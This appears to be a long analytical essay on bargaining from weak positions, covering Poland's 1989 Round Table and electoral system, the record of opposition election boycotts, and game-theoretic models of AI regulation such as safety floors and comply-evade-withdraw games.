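Kaminski's preferred alternative was the single transferable vote, in which voters rank the candidates. A candidate who reaches a set quota wins a seat, and votes above the quota pass to those voters' next choices. Candidates with the fewest votes drop out, and their votes transfer the same way. With 100,000 voters and four seats, the quota is 20,001. The party's 25,000 voters would be enough for one seat and Solidarity's 70,000 for three.

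The number of seats per district matters as much as the ranking. With two seats, the quota rises to 33,334, and the party would again get nothing. To help the party in the Senate, the negotiators would have had to merge provinces as well as change the ballot. Kaminski's result for the Sejm assumes three or four seats per district, which was typical. He argues that Solidarity would have accepted the single transferable vote, and that this system would have left the party critically better off.

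Kaminski partly blames the party's choice of majority voting on a lack of technical knowledge, but Hayden found that the party had the knowledge and ignored it. Stanisław Gebethner, a constitutional lawyer on the government's side, drew up a proportional system with 13 large districts. A senior official told him that the regional secretaries expected to win under majority voting and that the party would trust their instincts. Werblan wrote to Rakowski in March that majority voting would give the opposition all or nearly all the seats if it won 65–70% of the vote, which is almost exactly what happened.

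Hayden used the negotiations to test two theories of why dictatorships open up. Adam Przeworski argues that reformers inside a regime want only a "broadened dictatorship", and that democracy arrives because they miscalculate. Josep Colomer argues that reformers can be far-sighted and knowingly accept a halfway regime that may lead to democracy. Hayden found some support for Colomer in the decision to open talks, but the bargaining over the rules mostly fitted Przeworski's theory.

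Interviews given ten years later are weak evidence of what people foresaw, since people are reluctant to admit they gave away power by mistake. Ciosek's claim that he expected defeat is more believable than most, because the Solidarity negotiator Lech Kaczyński also remembered him warning at Magdalenka that the party would lose a free vote. Kwaśniewski said there would have been no free Senate election if his colleagues had foreseen the result.

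### The result

Solidarity won about 70% of the vote in June and the party about 25%. This gave Solidarity all 161 open seats in the Sejm and 99 of the 100 in the Senate. Solidarity had put up one candidate for each seat, while the party and its sympathisers had 186 candidates for the Senate and in one contest split their vote among seventeen of them.

The party's leaders lost even where they faced no opponents. They had put 35 prominent people, including Rakowski, on a national list for the Sejm, believing these seats were safe. But each candidate needed half the votes, and voters could cross out any name. Solidarity used its television time to show people how. Most of the candidates on the list lost, and the rules did not provide for a second round. Voters in the Soviet Union had crossed out official candidates in the same way shortly before, and Gebethner had warned the party about it.

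In August, the party's allies, the Peasant Party and the Democratic Party, abandoned it and joined Solidarity. Solidarity had been 70 seats short of a majority in the Sejm, and the two parties together had enough seats to make up the difference. Tadeusz Mazowiecki, a long-time adviser to the union, became prime minister.

Someone at party headquarters had considered that the party's allies might leave, although Hayden criticises the party for not even considering it. The February memo, which Hayden reprints, lists a coalition of the two allied parties, independents and the opposition as a possible majority, and notes that in an extreme case the party could lose its place in the government. The negotiators seem to have treated this as unlikely, which was reasonable only while they expected to do well in the election.

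### Guarantees and shifting power

The party had negotiated its guarantees when it controlled the police, the media and parliament, but it needed them after an election had shown how few people supported it. This is the commitment problem described earlier, which the political scientists James Fearon and Robert Powell used to explain why states sometimes fight when a settlement would leave both better off. A side that expects to decline may prefer to fight while it is still strong.

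Suppose, using invented numbers, that the two sides have 100 to divide in each of two periods. If the party uses force now, it can secure 65 in each period, or 130 in all, but much of the rest will be wasted. If it makes a deal, its share in the second period will depend on its strength at that time. If it expects to get 50 then, it needs at least 80 in the first period, which Solidarity can concede. If it expects only 20, it needs at least 110 in the first period, but only 100 is available. No deal is then possible, even though a deal would preserve the full 200.

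On this logic, the party might well have refused to hold the election if it had forecast the result correctly. Its overconfidence kept it from seeing the commitment problem and so made the agreement possible. Bargaining theorists usually treat overconfidence as a reason talks fail, because each side holds out for too much. In this case, it led the stronger side to concede more than it should have, because it expected the concessions to do it little harm.

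Negotiators saw that promises were a problem. At Magdalenka in January, Reykowski asked what mechanism would guarantee each partner's safety once Solidarity was legal. Wałęsa replied that they could put something in writing, "but that would achieve nothing."

Some of the guarantees held. When the national list collapsed, Solidarity could have left the seats empty, but it agreed to change the rules between the two rounds so that the party's side could fill them. Werblan considered this unconstitutional. Solidarity also accepted Jaruzelski as president. The historian James Bjork, in RRCHNM's *Solidarity Comes to Power*, explains that opposition leaders feared a military crackdown if they shut the party out. Jaruzelski's presidency survived because the army and the police backed it, but the party lost control of the government because it depended on allies who now had a better offer.

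### Would another voting system have saved the party?

Several Polish scholars doubt it. In *Instytucjonalne uwarunkowania zachowań wyborczych*, a lecture on how institutions shape voting, Raciborski reports Kaminski's estimate that the party could have won 7–9% of the Sejm's seats from the 35% open to competition. Those 32 to 41 seats would have reduced Solidarity to between 120 and 129. The two allied parties had 108 seats in the February draft. If they had changed sides with that number, a Solidarity-led coalition would have had between 228 and 237 seats, when it needed 231. Kaminski's alternative could therefore have made the new government very fragile or narrowly prevented it.

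Raciborski also notes that people would have behaved differently under a different law. Well-known opposition figures without Wałęsa's backing might have stood and won, and new kinds of candidate lists might have split the communist party sooner. More importantly, he argues, the party had lost almost everything that kept it in power. The economy was in crisis, the party was falling apart, and its support had been declining since the mid-1980s. He thinks the formal division of seats no longer mattered much after such a vote.

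It is also uncertain whether Solidarity would have agreed to the single transferable vote. Hieronim Kubiak, who took part in the Round Table on the government's side, says in a reply to Kaminski, *Dlaczego w 1989 roku zdecydowano się na ordynację większościową?* (1997), that both sides wanted majority voting. It suited Solidarity because people were voting for "Wałęsa's team" rather than for individual candidates, and a ranked ballot would have made those candidates compete with one another. Kubiak adds that nobody can test what would have happened under another law, since everything else might have changed too. That is true, but for the same reason nobody can test the claim that the party was bound to fall.

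The two accounts can be reconciled. Raciborski's argument is about whether communist rule could have lasted, while Kaminski's is strongest in explaining why it ended so quickly. With 35 more seats, the party would still have faced a bankrupt economy, but it might have governed for another year or two.

### Did Solidarity concede too much?

Some in the opposition thought so at the time, and radical groups such as Fighting Solidarity rejected the talks. Kennedy reports that critics argued the regime would have weakened further if Solidarity had waited longer, and that Poland could have had a revolution like Czechoslovakia's without making a deal with the people who had imposed martial law.

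Czechoslovakia is a poor test of this view, because its regime fell in November 1989, after the Polish vote had shown that communists could lose power peacefully. That spring, its government was still putting the dissident Václav Havel on trial and criticising the changes in Poland. The concessions also turned out to be minor. The ACE Project, an online encyclopedia of elections, notes that the parliament with reserved seats had a four-year term but was obsolete by 1990, and Poles elected a new one in October 1991. None of this answers the moral objection that a negotiated exit let officials of the old regime keep positions and money they did not deserve.

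Solidarity's leaders did not foresee any of this either. Wałęsa did not run for parliament because he expected the union to matter more than the election.

Soviet policy is a stronger reason to doubt that the bargaining itself deserves the credit. Jerzy Wiatr, a professor who advised the party, named Mikhail Gorbachev's policies first among the conditions that made the talks possible. Gorbachev had dropped Moscow's claim to a right to intervene if a communist government was in danger. Without that change, the party could have answered defeat with force and expected Soviet help.

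But the Soviet Union was also the reason the terms were restricted. Jaruzelski visited Moscow in late April and pointed to the reserved seats and the presidency to reassure Gorbachev, who was under pressure from Soviet conservatives. If Solidarity had demanded fully free elections in 1989, it might have got nothing. By accepting the limits, it got an election that Moscow would tolerate, and the limits lost most of their effect once people had voted.

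### What made acceptance pay

Some of the conditions behind Solidarity's success were visible before it signed. The party needed its participation, and the failed offer of ministries had shown that a more compliant partner could not provide the same benefit. Solidarity would also get legal status and access to television even if it won no seats. Under the rule for taking part set out earlier, these gains raise the value of losing, and the other side would find them awkward to take back. A testing agency is in a similar position if it gets documents and trained staff at the start of a programme with an AI developer, rather than only a promise of later access.

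Part of the process was also open to real competition, and the party could not easily explain away the public result. If the party had kept to its plan for an appointed Senate, Solidarity could have been just as popular, but nobody could have counted its support. Solidarity was also organised enough to use the opening, which required discipline over candidates and clear instructions to voters about a confusing ballot.

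The party's misjudgement is harder to look for in advance, because the weaker side would have to know more than its opponent to see it clearly. Such misjudgements may also become rarer with practice. Benoit and Hayden (2004), in *Institutional change and persistence*, studied five changes to Poland's electoral system between 1989 and 2001 and found that parties backed the laws they expected to give them more seats, increasingly consistently over time. But Kaminski (2002), in *Do Parties Benefit from Electoral Manipulation?*, found that parties gained very little from their efforts to get favourable laws between 1989 and 1993. According to the working-paper version, they supported the law that turned out worse for them about as often as the better one.

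## Election boycotts: what refusing to take part achieves

The political scientists Steven Levitsky and Lucan Way use the term *competitive authoritarianism* for regimes in which elections are unfair but the opposition can sometimes win. Opposition parties are legal and can gain seats, but the government campaigns with public money, dominates the media and uses the courts against its critics. *Perversity, futility, complicity* (Miklosi, 2026) gives Mexico in 2000, Malaysia in 2018 and Poland in 2023 as examples of autocrats losing such elections.

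An opposition party in one of these countries has much the same choice as Solidarity had in 1989. It can compete under rules that favour the government, or boycott the election by putting up no candidates and asking its supporters not to vote. Researchers know more about this choice in elections than in most other restricted processes, because elections recur, their results are public, and the same party often joins one and boycotts the next. There are also many cases to study. *Threaten but Participate* (Frankel, 2010) reports that parties boycotted 4% of elections worldwide in 1989 and 15% in 2002. *Boycott strategy of opposition parties in authoritarian regimes* (Ahadli, 2024) cites an estimate that 89% of boycotts happen in countries rated "partly free" or "not free".

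### Frankel's 171 cases

Matthew Frankel studied 171 threatened and actual boycotts of national elections between 1990 and 2009 for the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. He concluded that threatening a boycott can win concessions, but that carrying one out nearly always leaves the party worse off. Only about 4% of the cases ended well for the boycotting party.

A party that boycotts an election is left without seats, so it has no jobs or public money to offer its supporters, and it often splits over the decision to boycott. In 1996 Zambia's former ruling party, UNIP, boycotted an election although many of its 26 members of parliament wanted to defend their seats, and it nearly disappeared. The government may also gain enough seats to change the constitution. After a boycott in Togo in 2002, the ruling party won 90% of the seats and abolished presidential term limits. Foreign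 governments usually do not help boycotters. The United States recognised the result of Mali's 1997 election even though the opposition had stayed away and reported turnout was below 10%.

The 4% figure is hard to interpret because Frankel published no list of cases, no rules for classifying them and no definition of a positive outcome. In his examples, a positive outcome means that the government fell or held a new election, or that the boycotters blocked an appointment. The 171 cases include threats that parties never carried out, but the 4%, or about seven cases, can't include all the threats that worked, because the paper describes five of those as well as several successful boycotts. The success rate for actual boycotts must therefore be somewhat higher. If 50 of the 171 cases were only threats, for example, seven successes out of the other 121 would be about 6%. That is still very low,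 but the paper gives no comparable figure for threats, so its claim that they work much better is based on only a few examples.

### Iraq, South Africa and Venezuela

Sunni parties threatened to boycott Iraq's January 2005 election unless they got a timetable for American withdrawal and an end to the plan to treat the whole country as a single constituency, which they thought would favour Shia parties. They got neither and boycotted. Sunni parties won 5 of the 275 seats, so they had little say when parliament drafted a new constitution, and they could not stop it. They took part in the next election, that December, and won 55 seats.

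Part of that gain came from a change in the voting system. The December election used provincial constituencies, so Sunni areas no longer lost as many seats when their turnout was low. But the boycott still hurt the Sunni parties badly, because the parliament elected in January wrote the constitution. A party that skips an ordinary election can come back at the next one, but this election settled the rules for later ones.

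In South Africa in 1994, the threat of a boycott won concessions. Nelson Mandela's African National Congress (ANC) was certain to win the first election after apartheid, but Mandela was under pressure at home and abroad to make it fully representative. Mangosuthu Buthelezi, who led the Zulu-based Inkatha party, threatened to stay out unless KwaZulu, his home region, became a separate homeland. He didn't get a homeland, but he did get more autonomy for the region and the removal of a single-ballot system that would have treated all votes alike wherever people cast them. Inkatha then took part and beat the ANC in KwaZulu.

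Both concessions were worth most to a party whose support was concentrated in one region. They also made the election look more complete, which was what Mandela needed. Inkatha had little overall power but considerable issue-specific power, since no other party's participation could replace its own. The Sunni parties' absence also damaged an election that was supposed to be representative, but the organisers went ahead without them.

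Venezuela's opposition had no such influence over Hugo Chávez. In 2005 its four leading parties, which held 41 seats, pulled out of the congressional election in protest at his heavy-handed rule, and his side won every seat. Chávez said the opposition was staying away because it had no public support. Frankel blames the boycott for the laws that later strengthened Chávez's powers and for the end of presidential term limits, although ending term limits also required a referendum, which Chávez won in 2009.

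Later events in Venezuela complicate the lesson, because the government did not respect the majority that the opposition won by taking part. The opposition went back to contesting elections, and in 2015 it won about two thirds of the seats in the National Assembly. The Supreme Court, which the government controlled, then stripped the assembly of most of its power.

### When a boycott can stop the process

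In each successful boycott in Frankel's study, the boycotters could keep the government from carrying on as normal. In Bangladesh in February 1996, the opposition Awami League combined its boycott with strikes that shut down the country. The ruling party won 205 of 207 seats but could not govern, and agreed to another election under a caretaker government. The Awami League took part this time and won the most seats. In Peru in 2000, Alejandro Toledo withdrew from a presidential run-off after a fraudulent first round and led mass demonstrations. The Organization of American States refused to endorse the result, President Alberto Fujimori resigned within months, and Toledo won the next election. In Thailand in 2006, protests during a boycott led the prime minister to step down and the courts to annul the vote, but the army took power five months later.

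A boycott can also have legal force, because some parliaments can elect a president only if enough members attend, so a large minority can block the vote by staying away. Moldova's opposition did this in 2000 and forced a new parliamentary election, but the Communists won it and elected their candidate anyway. In 2005 one of the boycotting parties did better by trading its attendance for action on several laws. In Turkey, the main secular party blocked a president in the same way, then fell from 178 seats to 112 at the next election.

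An article from City St George's, a London university, gives three conditions for an effective boycott: a vulnerable regime, a united opposition and a favourable international situation. It found none of them in Venezuela in 2025, since the government could count on the army and the opposition was divided. The conditions are sensible, but they would also help an opposition that took part. A condition favours a boycott over voting only if it means that the opposition's absence itself harms the government, as it did with the strikes in Bangladesh and the attendance rule in Moldova.

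In AI oversight, a regulator can publish a code of practice without any particular company's signature, so one company's refusal to sign may change little. But a government that depends on one developer's model is in a weaker position if that developer refuses its terms.

### Why a party boycotts one election and joins the next

Experienced parties keep boycotting elections even though boycotts often fail. *Why do opposition parties boycott elections?* (2026), in the Journal of Theoretical Politics, starts from this puzzle, noting that a boycott appears only to confirm the government's victory and that few studies have systematically examined parties' motives.

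Unfair rules alone don't seem to explain why parties boycott elections. In Jordan, the main Islamist party, the Islamic Action Front, boycotted the parliamentary elections of 1997 and 2010 in protest at the election law. It took part in 1993, 2003 and 2007 under the same law, so something other than the law must have changed.

Buttorff and Dion (2017), in *Participation and boycott in authoritarian elections*, use a formal model in which the opposition can take part, boycott or mobilise people against the government, and has to choose without knowing how strong the regime is. As Ahadli summarises the result, the opposition boycotts when it thinks the regime is weak and supporters are easy to mobilise, because it then expects the government to retreat and offer reforms. When the regime looks strong, the opposition takes part, because the seats on offer are worth more than a protest that will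 probably fail.

A much simpler calculation, with invented numbers, shows why this could produce the pattern in Jordan. Suppose that taking part is worth 15 to a party. A boycott backed by protests costs 10 to organise. It brings reforms worth 60 if the regime is weak and nothing if it is strong. If q is the party's estimate of the chance that the regime is weak, it should boycott when

60q − 10 > 15,

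which means when q is above about 42%. If police tactics raise the cost of protest from 10 to 30, q has to be above 75%. The party can therefore switch from taking part to boycotting and back again without any change in the law or in the seats it expects to win.

In this example, a party that expected more seats would be less inclined to boycott. An earlier version of the theory leaves out expected seats. Buttorff (2011) argues in *Legitimacy and the politics of opposition*, a dissertation on the Middle East and North Africa, that parties respond mainly to changes in how legitimate they believe the regime to be. According to the project report on the grants database Grantome, electoral prospects under authoritarian rule do not affect whether the opposition takes part, boycotts or triggers a crisis, though they do matter in democracies. The audience debated this claim at length when Buttorff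 presented an early draft, along with how to define legitimacy in such a regime, according to a post on the political science site Good Authority.

The definition matters because the theory could otherwise become circular. If a boycott were the only sign that a party thought the regime was weak, no case could count against the theory. Buttorff's later book tries to avoid this by tracing the opposition's beliefs to "centers of power", such as the army and Western governments, whose support keeps a regime stable. A researcher can look for signs that this support is weakening before the party decides whether to boycott.

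### Do boycotts cause the losses?

Frankel compares what happened to parties that boycotted with what they might have won by taking part. But parties that expect a humiliating defeat have a good reason to boycott. If many boycotters would have lost anyway, boycotts will look more harmful than they are.

Suppose there are 100 weak parties and 100 strong ones, and that boycotting has no effect. Over the next few years, weak parties gain influence 10% of the time and strong ones 60% of the time. If 80 of the weak parties and 20 of the strong ones boycott, 20 of the 100 boycotters will gain influence, compared with 50 of the 100 parties that take part. This gap exists only because most of the boycotters are weak, but it makes boycotting appear to cut a party's chances by more than half.

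Ahadli finds that Azerbaijan fits this pattern. Its two traditional opposition parties boycotted the presidential elections of 1998, 2008, 2018 and 2024, when they considered themselves weaker than the government. Neither boycotting nor taking part achieved much, since the ruling party has won every national election since 1993. However, Ahadli also reports the opposite result from a comparison of 124 countries, in which oppositions were more likely to boycott when they had more public support than the government. If that is the usual pattern, many boycotters skipped elections they might have done well in. Cameroon's three main opposition parties, for instance, boycotted the 1997 presidential election five years after winning 56% of the parliamentary vote between them.

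Comparing the same group with itself removes some of the problem.

| Group | After a boycott | After taking part |
|---|---|---|
| Sunni parties, Iraq | 5 of 275 seats (January 2005) | 55 of 275 (December 2005) |
| Islamists, Jordan | 5 of 80 seats (by 2000) | 17 of 110 (2003) |
| Main Shia party, Bahrain | None (2002) | 18 of 40 (2006) |

These figures leave little doubt that parties lose seats by boycotting elections, but this is almost true by definition, since a party can't win seats it doesn't contest. It is less clear how much the seats mattered in parliaments with limited powers, or whether the boycotts weakened the governments in the longer run. In an article on Burundi, also on Good Authority, a researcher who studies boycotts reports that they raise an incumbent's risk of losing power later, which would help the opposition as a whole, although they may weaken the individual parties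 that carry them out.

Frankel's time horizon may also have been too short. In a Brookings article, he thought Abdullah Abdullah, who had withdrawn from Afghanistan's 2009 presidential run-off, was much more likely to end up like Kenneth Kaunda, the UNIP leader whose career ended with the Zambian boycott, than like Toledo. But Abdullah won the most votes in the first round of the 2014 presidential election and then became chief executive in a power-sharing government.

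The comparison between threats and boycotts has a different flaw. It can make threats look more successful than they are, because a party whose threat fails often goes on to boycott, and its case may then be counted as a failed boycott instead of a failed threat. Iraq's Sunni parties threatened a boycott, won nothing and carried it out, yet the paper treats their case as evidence against boycotts rather than against threats. Suppose that 100 parties threaten to boycott. Of these, 30 win concessions and take part, 20 back down and take part anyway, and 50 boycott. Threats succeeded 30% of the time, but counting only the 50 parties that took part gives a success rate of 60%.

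Politicians have cited Frankel's findings as if these questions were settled. In 2018 the economist Francisco Rodríguez used them to argue that Venezuelans should vote in an expected constitutional referendum. Caracas Chronicles' *On Boycotts, Futility, and Playing Checkers while G2 Plays Chess* (2018) replied that the academic literature does not show that boycotts are futile, and that believing it does makes it easier for the government to divide the opposition.

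### What else a boycott can do

In *Beyond Abstention*, van Baalen, Bjarnesen and colleagues review all election boycotts between 1945 and 2024 and argue that Frankel and others are wrong to measure success by concessions and democratisation, because boycotts have several other functions. They sort these functions by whether a boycott is meant to express something or to achieve a practical result, and by whether it is aimed at the regime or at the opposition's own side. A boycott can show how unpopular a government is or protect candidates and supporters from violence. It may also lead members of the ruling coalition to compete with each other, because they have no opposition to fight.

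Boycotts can also hold the opposition together. Schmidmayr (2012), in *Conceptual Reflections on Boycott*, describes boycotts in the Arab world as a way for parties both to bargain with the government and to keep their own supporters. Solidarity's leaders had a similar reason for turning down ministries in 1988. In a dissertation on how dictators win over opposition leaders, Buckles argues that accepting the government's offers is dangerous for leaders who depend heavily on grassroots activists, because the activists may turn on them.

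Inclusive Peace (2024), a peacebuilding organisation, notes that boycotts can save an opposition's resources but can also split it, and that a partial boycott may be the worst outcome. In Serbia in 1997, one opposition leader broke an agreement to boycott and took part while the others stayed out, and Slobodan Milošević's side won an election that a united opposition would probably have won. In Zimbabwe in 2005, the Movement for Democratic Change split over whether to contest elections to a new senate.

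A boycott can also harm a party long after the campaign ends. In February 2020 the Cameroon Renaissance Movement, whose leader had been the main challenger in the 2018 presidential election, boycotted parliamentary and local elections. The Nkafu Policy Institute, a Cameroonian think tank, points out that this left the party with no seats in parliament or on local councils for five years.

Judging boycotts by their functions makes it hard to count any of them as a failure, because nearly every boycott expresses something or protects somebody. A current project at the Nordic Africa Institute deals with this by comparing each boycott with what the opposition was trying to achieve, including aims it did not state publicly. That is a fairer test, but unstated aims are hard to establish, and a party whose boycott has failed has an incentive to say afterwards that it only wanted to make a point.

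### The democrat's dilemma

Political theorists also ask whether it is wrong to take part in an unfair election. People who want democracy may help an autocrat look like an elected leader if they vote, even for the opposition, but they may give up their best chance of removing the autocrat peacefully if they stay at home. Theorists call this the *democrat's dilemma*.

*Perversity, futility, complicity* examines three objections to taking part in an unfair election: that it harms the prospects for democracy, that it is morally futile because such an election can't give anyone the right to govern, and that it is wrong in itself because those who take part become complicit in the deception.

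The rule for taking part includes the harm of making an unfair election look legitimate, which depends on what other people believe. If everyone at home and abroad already knows the election is unfair, taking part misleads nobody and that harm is close to zero. Someone who thinks complicity is wrong in itself will still object, just as a person might refuse to sign a false statement that nobody will read. The complicity objection seems stronger against party leaders than against voters, because a well-known candidate does far more than a single ballot to make an election look genuine.

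Miklosi concludes that none of the objections is decisive and that democrats should usually take part because it is often the least bad option, even though doing so often compromises them morally. Elections are the only legitimate way to change the government in a democracy, but not in an autocracy, so boycotts and other resistance are morally permissible under autocratic rule. The best choice depends on the facts of each case.

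This makes the moral question depend heavily on the practical one. The case for voting is strongest where the opposition might win, or might at least deny the government the majority it needs to change the constitution, as the opposition in Togo failed to do. The case weakens as elections become less competitive, and in a fully staged election with a known result, voting has almost no benefit to weigh against the complicity. A party may be unable to tell in advance which kind of election it is facing. Governments can misjudge this too, as the Polish communists did in 1989.

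### Threatening to boycott and taking part anyway

Frankel advises opposition parties to threaten a boycott but take part. This can work for a single party if the government is unsure what it will do. If every party followed the advice, the government would know that they would take part in the end and would have no reason to concede anything.

Suppose a government would lose 40 units of value through damaged legitimacy if a party boycotted an election, and 10 units by making the concession that would prevent the boycott. It should concede if it thinks the chance of a boycott is above 25%. If parties have carried out only one threat in ten, the government expects to lose 4 units by ignoring the threat and 10 by conceding, so it will ignore the threat. Parties therefore have to carry out a boycott sometimes for threats to work. The party that does so bears the full burden of its boycott, while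 much of the benefit goes to other parties or to the same party years later.

Frankel also advises governments, and this advice undermines his advice to oppositions. He tells ruling parties that they need not fear boycotts and should be wary of conceding much to prevent one. In Albania in 1997, for example, the government changed an election law after the Socialists threatened a boycott, and the Socialists then beat it at the polls. A government that followed Frankel's advice would concede little and leave the opposition to either boycott or back down.

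Bluffing is also difficult. A party that intends to take part has to register candidates and voters in time, and the government can see it doing so. If the party delays to make its threat look serious, it may damage its own campaign. Zimbabwe's Movement for Democratic Change lost 16 seats in the 2005 parliamentary election, partly because its hesitation over a boycott had kept registration down.

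A party's threat to boycott is more credible if it could organise strikes or if a court might annul the vote. Angry activists can also make the threat more credible, because a leader who would lose the party's support by accepting bad terms has a good reason to refuse them. The internal pressure that makes boycotts look irrational to outsiders may therefore persuade a government to offer better terms.

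## Game-theoretic models of AI regulation

In the election disputes, governments sometimes changed the rules to keep an opposition party from withdrawing. Formal models of AI regulation mostly don't let a regulator do the same to keep a company from leaving. The regulator sets a rule, and companies obey it, get around it or leave. The models differ in who moves first, how a company can refuse and who knows what, and these assumptions largely determine which side is weaker.

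### Safety floors for two companies

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a product that two companies build in turn. A developer trains a general-purpose model, and a specialist adapts it for a particular use, such as medical screening. Before they start, a regulator sets a minimum level of safety (a *safety floor*) for one or both of them. The two companies agree on how to divide the revenue. The developer then decides how much safety to build in, and the specialist decides how much to add. If either company drops out, both earn nothing.

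Only the two companies bargain. The regulator announces the floors, takes no further part, and has no payoff in the model.

In the simplest version, safety is the only thing customers pay for. Each unit of safety brings in revenue of 1, and a company that contributes x units pays x². If the two companies split the revenue equally, a company earns x/2 from its own contribution of x, so each does best by contributing 0.25. The product reaches a safety level of 0.5, and each company makes a profit of 0.25 − 0.0625 = 0.1875.

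If the regulator sets a floor of 0.49 for the specialist alone, safety falls from 0.5 to 0.49, even though the companies already exceeded the floor. The developer can now contribute nothing and leave the specialist to build all 0.49. The specialist still participates because it earns 0.245 at a cost of 0.2401, for a profit of about 0.005. The developer's profit rises to 0.245. Without the floor, contributing nothing would reduce the developer's profit to 0.125, because the specialist would still add only 0.25.

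The fall in safety is small only because the floor is so close to the unregulated level. When revenue is split equally, any floor between 0.375 and 0.5 reduces safety, and a floor of 0.38 would cut it by almost a quarter. Laufer and colleagues prove that, with costs of this form, for any revenue split that gives both companies a share, some weak floor on the specialist will reduce safety. The range of harmful floors is wider when the developer has the larger share.

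In the paper's example, the companies choose whichever split gives them the highest combined profit. With the floor at 0.49, the developer gets 87.75% of the revenue and the specialist makes no profit. A real specialist would be unlikely to agree to that without some other payment. But the same floor also backfired in simulations that used Nash bargaining, which requires both companies to gain.

A stricter minimum standard does not backfire, but the companies' profits depend heavily on who has to meet it. The next table also assumes an equal split.

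| Safety floor | Developer's contribution | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 0.49 for the specialist | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| 1 for the specialist | 0.29 | 1 | 0.414 | 0 |
| 0.5 for the developer | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.313 |
| 0.5 for the developer, 1 for the specialist | 0.50 | 1 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

With floors on both companies, safety doubles and both make more money than they would without regulation. Without floors, each company pays the full cost of its own safety work but gets only half of the revenue from it, so both do too little even for their own good. They would each make 0.25 if they both contributed 0.5, but neither can rely on the other's promise to do so. Once the developer has contributed 0.5, the specialist can make 0.313 by adding only 0.25, which leaves the developer with 0.125.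 The floors make both contributions mandatory, so the companies don't have to rely on promises. Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why some companies openly call for regulation.

In the table, the developer does best when a strict floor applies only to the specialist, so we would expect a developer with influence over the rules to argue for regulating how people use AI rather than the models themselves. The companies' shared benefit from a floor also depends on customers being willing to pay for safety. If the harm falls on people who are not customers, a floor that protects them may simply cost both companies money.

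*A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar game to study legal exemptions for open-source models. The regulator decides how open a model must be to qualify and how much developers must pay for models that don't. The developer chooses whether to release its model and how open to make it. In general, the better the model performs initially, the more the developer prefers to keep it closed, because it can charge for access. Again, the developer bargains over revenue with a specialist but cannot negotiate the openness threshold with the regulator.

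### Leaders and followers

In a *Stackelberg game*, one player, the leader, commits to a choice, anticipating how the other, the follower, will respond after seeing it. In *A Game-Theoretic Framework for AI Governance*, Zhang, Yue and Fang (2023) model regulators and AI companies this way and argue that who should lead depends on what the AI is used for.

An example with invented payoffs shows why the order of moves matters. A developer can release a model carefully or fast, and a regulator can adopt a strict rule or a light one.

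| | Strict rule | Light rule |
|---|---|---|
| Careful release | Developer 30, regulator 50 | Developer 40, regulator 40 |
| Fast release | Developer 10, regulator 10 | Developer 60, regulator 20 |

If the regulator moves first with a binding strict rule, the developer releases carefully, because that gives it a payoff of 30 instead of 10. If the developer moves first with a fast release, a strict rule would mean withdrawing a product that people already use. The regulator then prefers the light rule, and the developer gets 60. Each side gets 30 more by moving first than by moving second.

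Zhang and colleagues would let companies lead in ordinary civilian uses, where regulators find it hard to foresee how the technology will develop and mistakes, such as a bad shopping recommendation, do relatively little harm. They want the regulator to lead in military and safety-critical uses, where a mistake may be irreversible and companies do not bear all the harm it causes. The regulator should also lead for any system above a set level of capability. They leave calculating the results for particular cases to later work.

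The framework treats leadership as a role that society can assign, but a party leads only if it cannot easily take back its first move. In the example, a regulator that merely announces a strict rule will want to relent if the developer releases fast anyway, so it needs a statute or another commitment of the kind Schelling described. A developer needs no such commitment if its release is already hard to reverse, as when anyone can download the model. The developer may therefore end up leading in the areas where Zhang and colleagues most want the regulator to lead.

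### Comply, evade or withdraw

In *AI regulation*, Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold describe a three-step game. First, a government decides whether to regulate a technology within its borders. Companies then comply, withdraw from the market, or evade the rule by moving the regulated activity to a country with lighter rules while still serving customers in the first country. If companies evade, the government can tolerate it or escalate, usually by extending its law to activity abroad.

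Google Books is one of their examples of evasion. Google scanned books in the United States, where copyright law was more favourable, and also offered the service in Europe. Their example of escalation is the US CLOUD Act of 2018. Congress passed it after a court ruled that Microsoft did not have to give the FBI emails stored in Europe. The act requires American companies to hand over data under a warrant, wherever they store it.

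The article describes the game in words, but an example with invented numbers shows how the outcomes arise. Suppose a developer earns 100 in a country, complying with a new rule would cost it 30, and moving the regulated work abroad would cost 10. Compliance is worth 25 to the government, and enforcing the rule abroad would cost it 15. If the developer evades, the government will escalate, because 25 is more than 15. The developer would then pay for both the move and compliance, leaving it with 60. It can foresee this, so it complies and keeps 70.

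Changing the numbers produces the other outcomes:

- **No regulation.** If enforcement abroad costs 35, the government will tolerate evasion. It may decide not to pass a rule that companies will evade.
- **A mix of compliance and evasion.** Enforcement abroad still costs 35, but some companies own large data centres in the country and would have to spend 50 to move. They comply, while companies that can move for 10 evade.
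- **Withdrawal.** If compliance costs 120 and the government would block evasion, the developer leaves, because staying would lose it money.

Companies can leave a market to avoid its rules, as Google and Meta did in China. They can also withdraw partially. In a ProMarket article, Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold point out that Apple and Meta have released their newest AI models in Europe late or not at all, and that the companies gave unclear law as the reason.

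In this game, a developer can withdraw in response to a rule but cannot use withdrawal to bargain over it. A developer that would keep 70 by complying cannot credibly threaten to leave. The three steps also omit what the government loses if a developer leaves, so they cannot show a government softening a rule to keep the developer.

In a global version of the game, companies can reward a country for light rules by bringing it jobs and exports, as technology companies did in Ireland. Governments also compete for AI companies, which gives the companies leverage. Countries' rules may then stay different but compatible, converge by agreement, follow those of one large jurisdiction or split into separate national systems. For AI, Lancieri and colleagues expect mostly fragmentation with occasional cooperation, because too much is at stake for countries to accept someone else's rules.

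### Paying private regulators to stay vigilant

Some proposals call for a *regulatory market*, in which the government sets safety targets and requires AI companies to hire licensed private regulators to check compliance. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) examines how the government should pay these regulators.

The model treats AI companies as competitors in a race. In one of the main examples, a reckless company, which skips safety work, develops its product 1.5 times as fast but has a 60% chance of causing a disaster that wipes out its gains. Two careful companies can each expect a payoff of 49, and two reckless ones can each expect 30, so both would do better if both were careful. But a careful company that races a reckless one nearly always loses, and its payoff is −1. A company that expects its rival to be reckless will therefore be reckless too.

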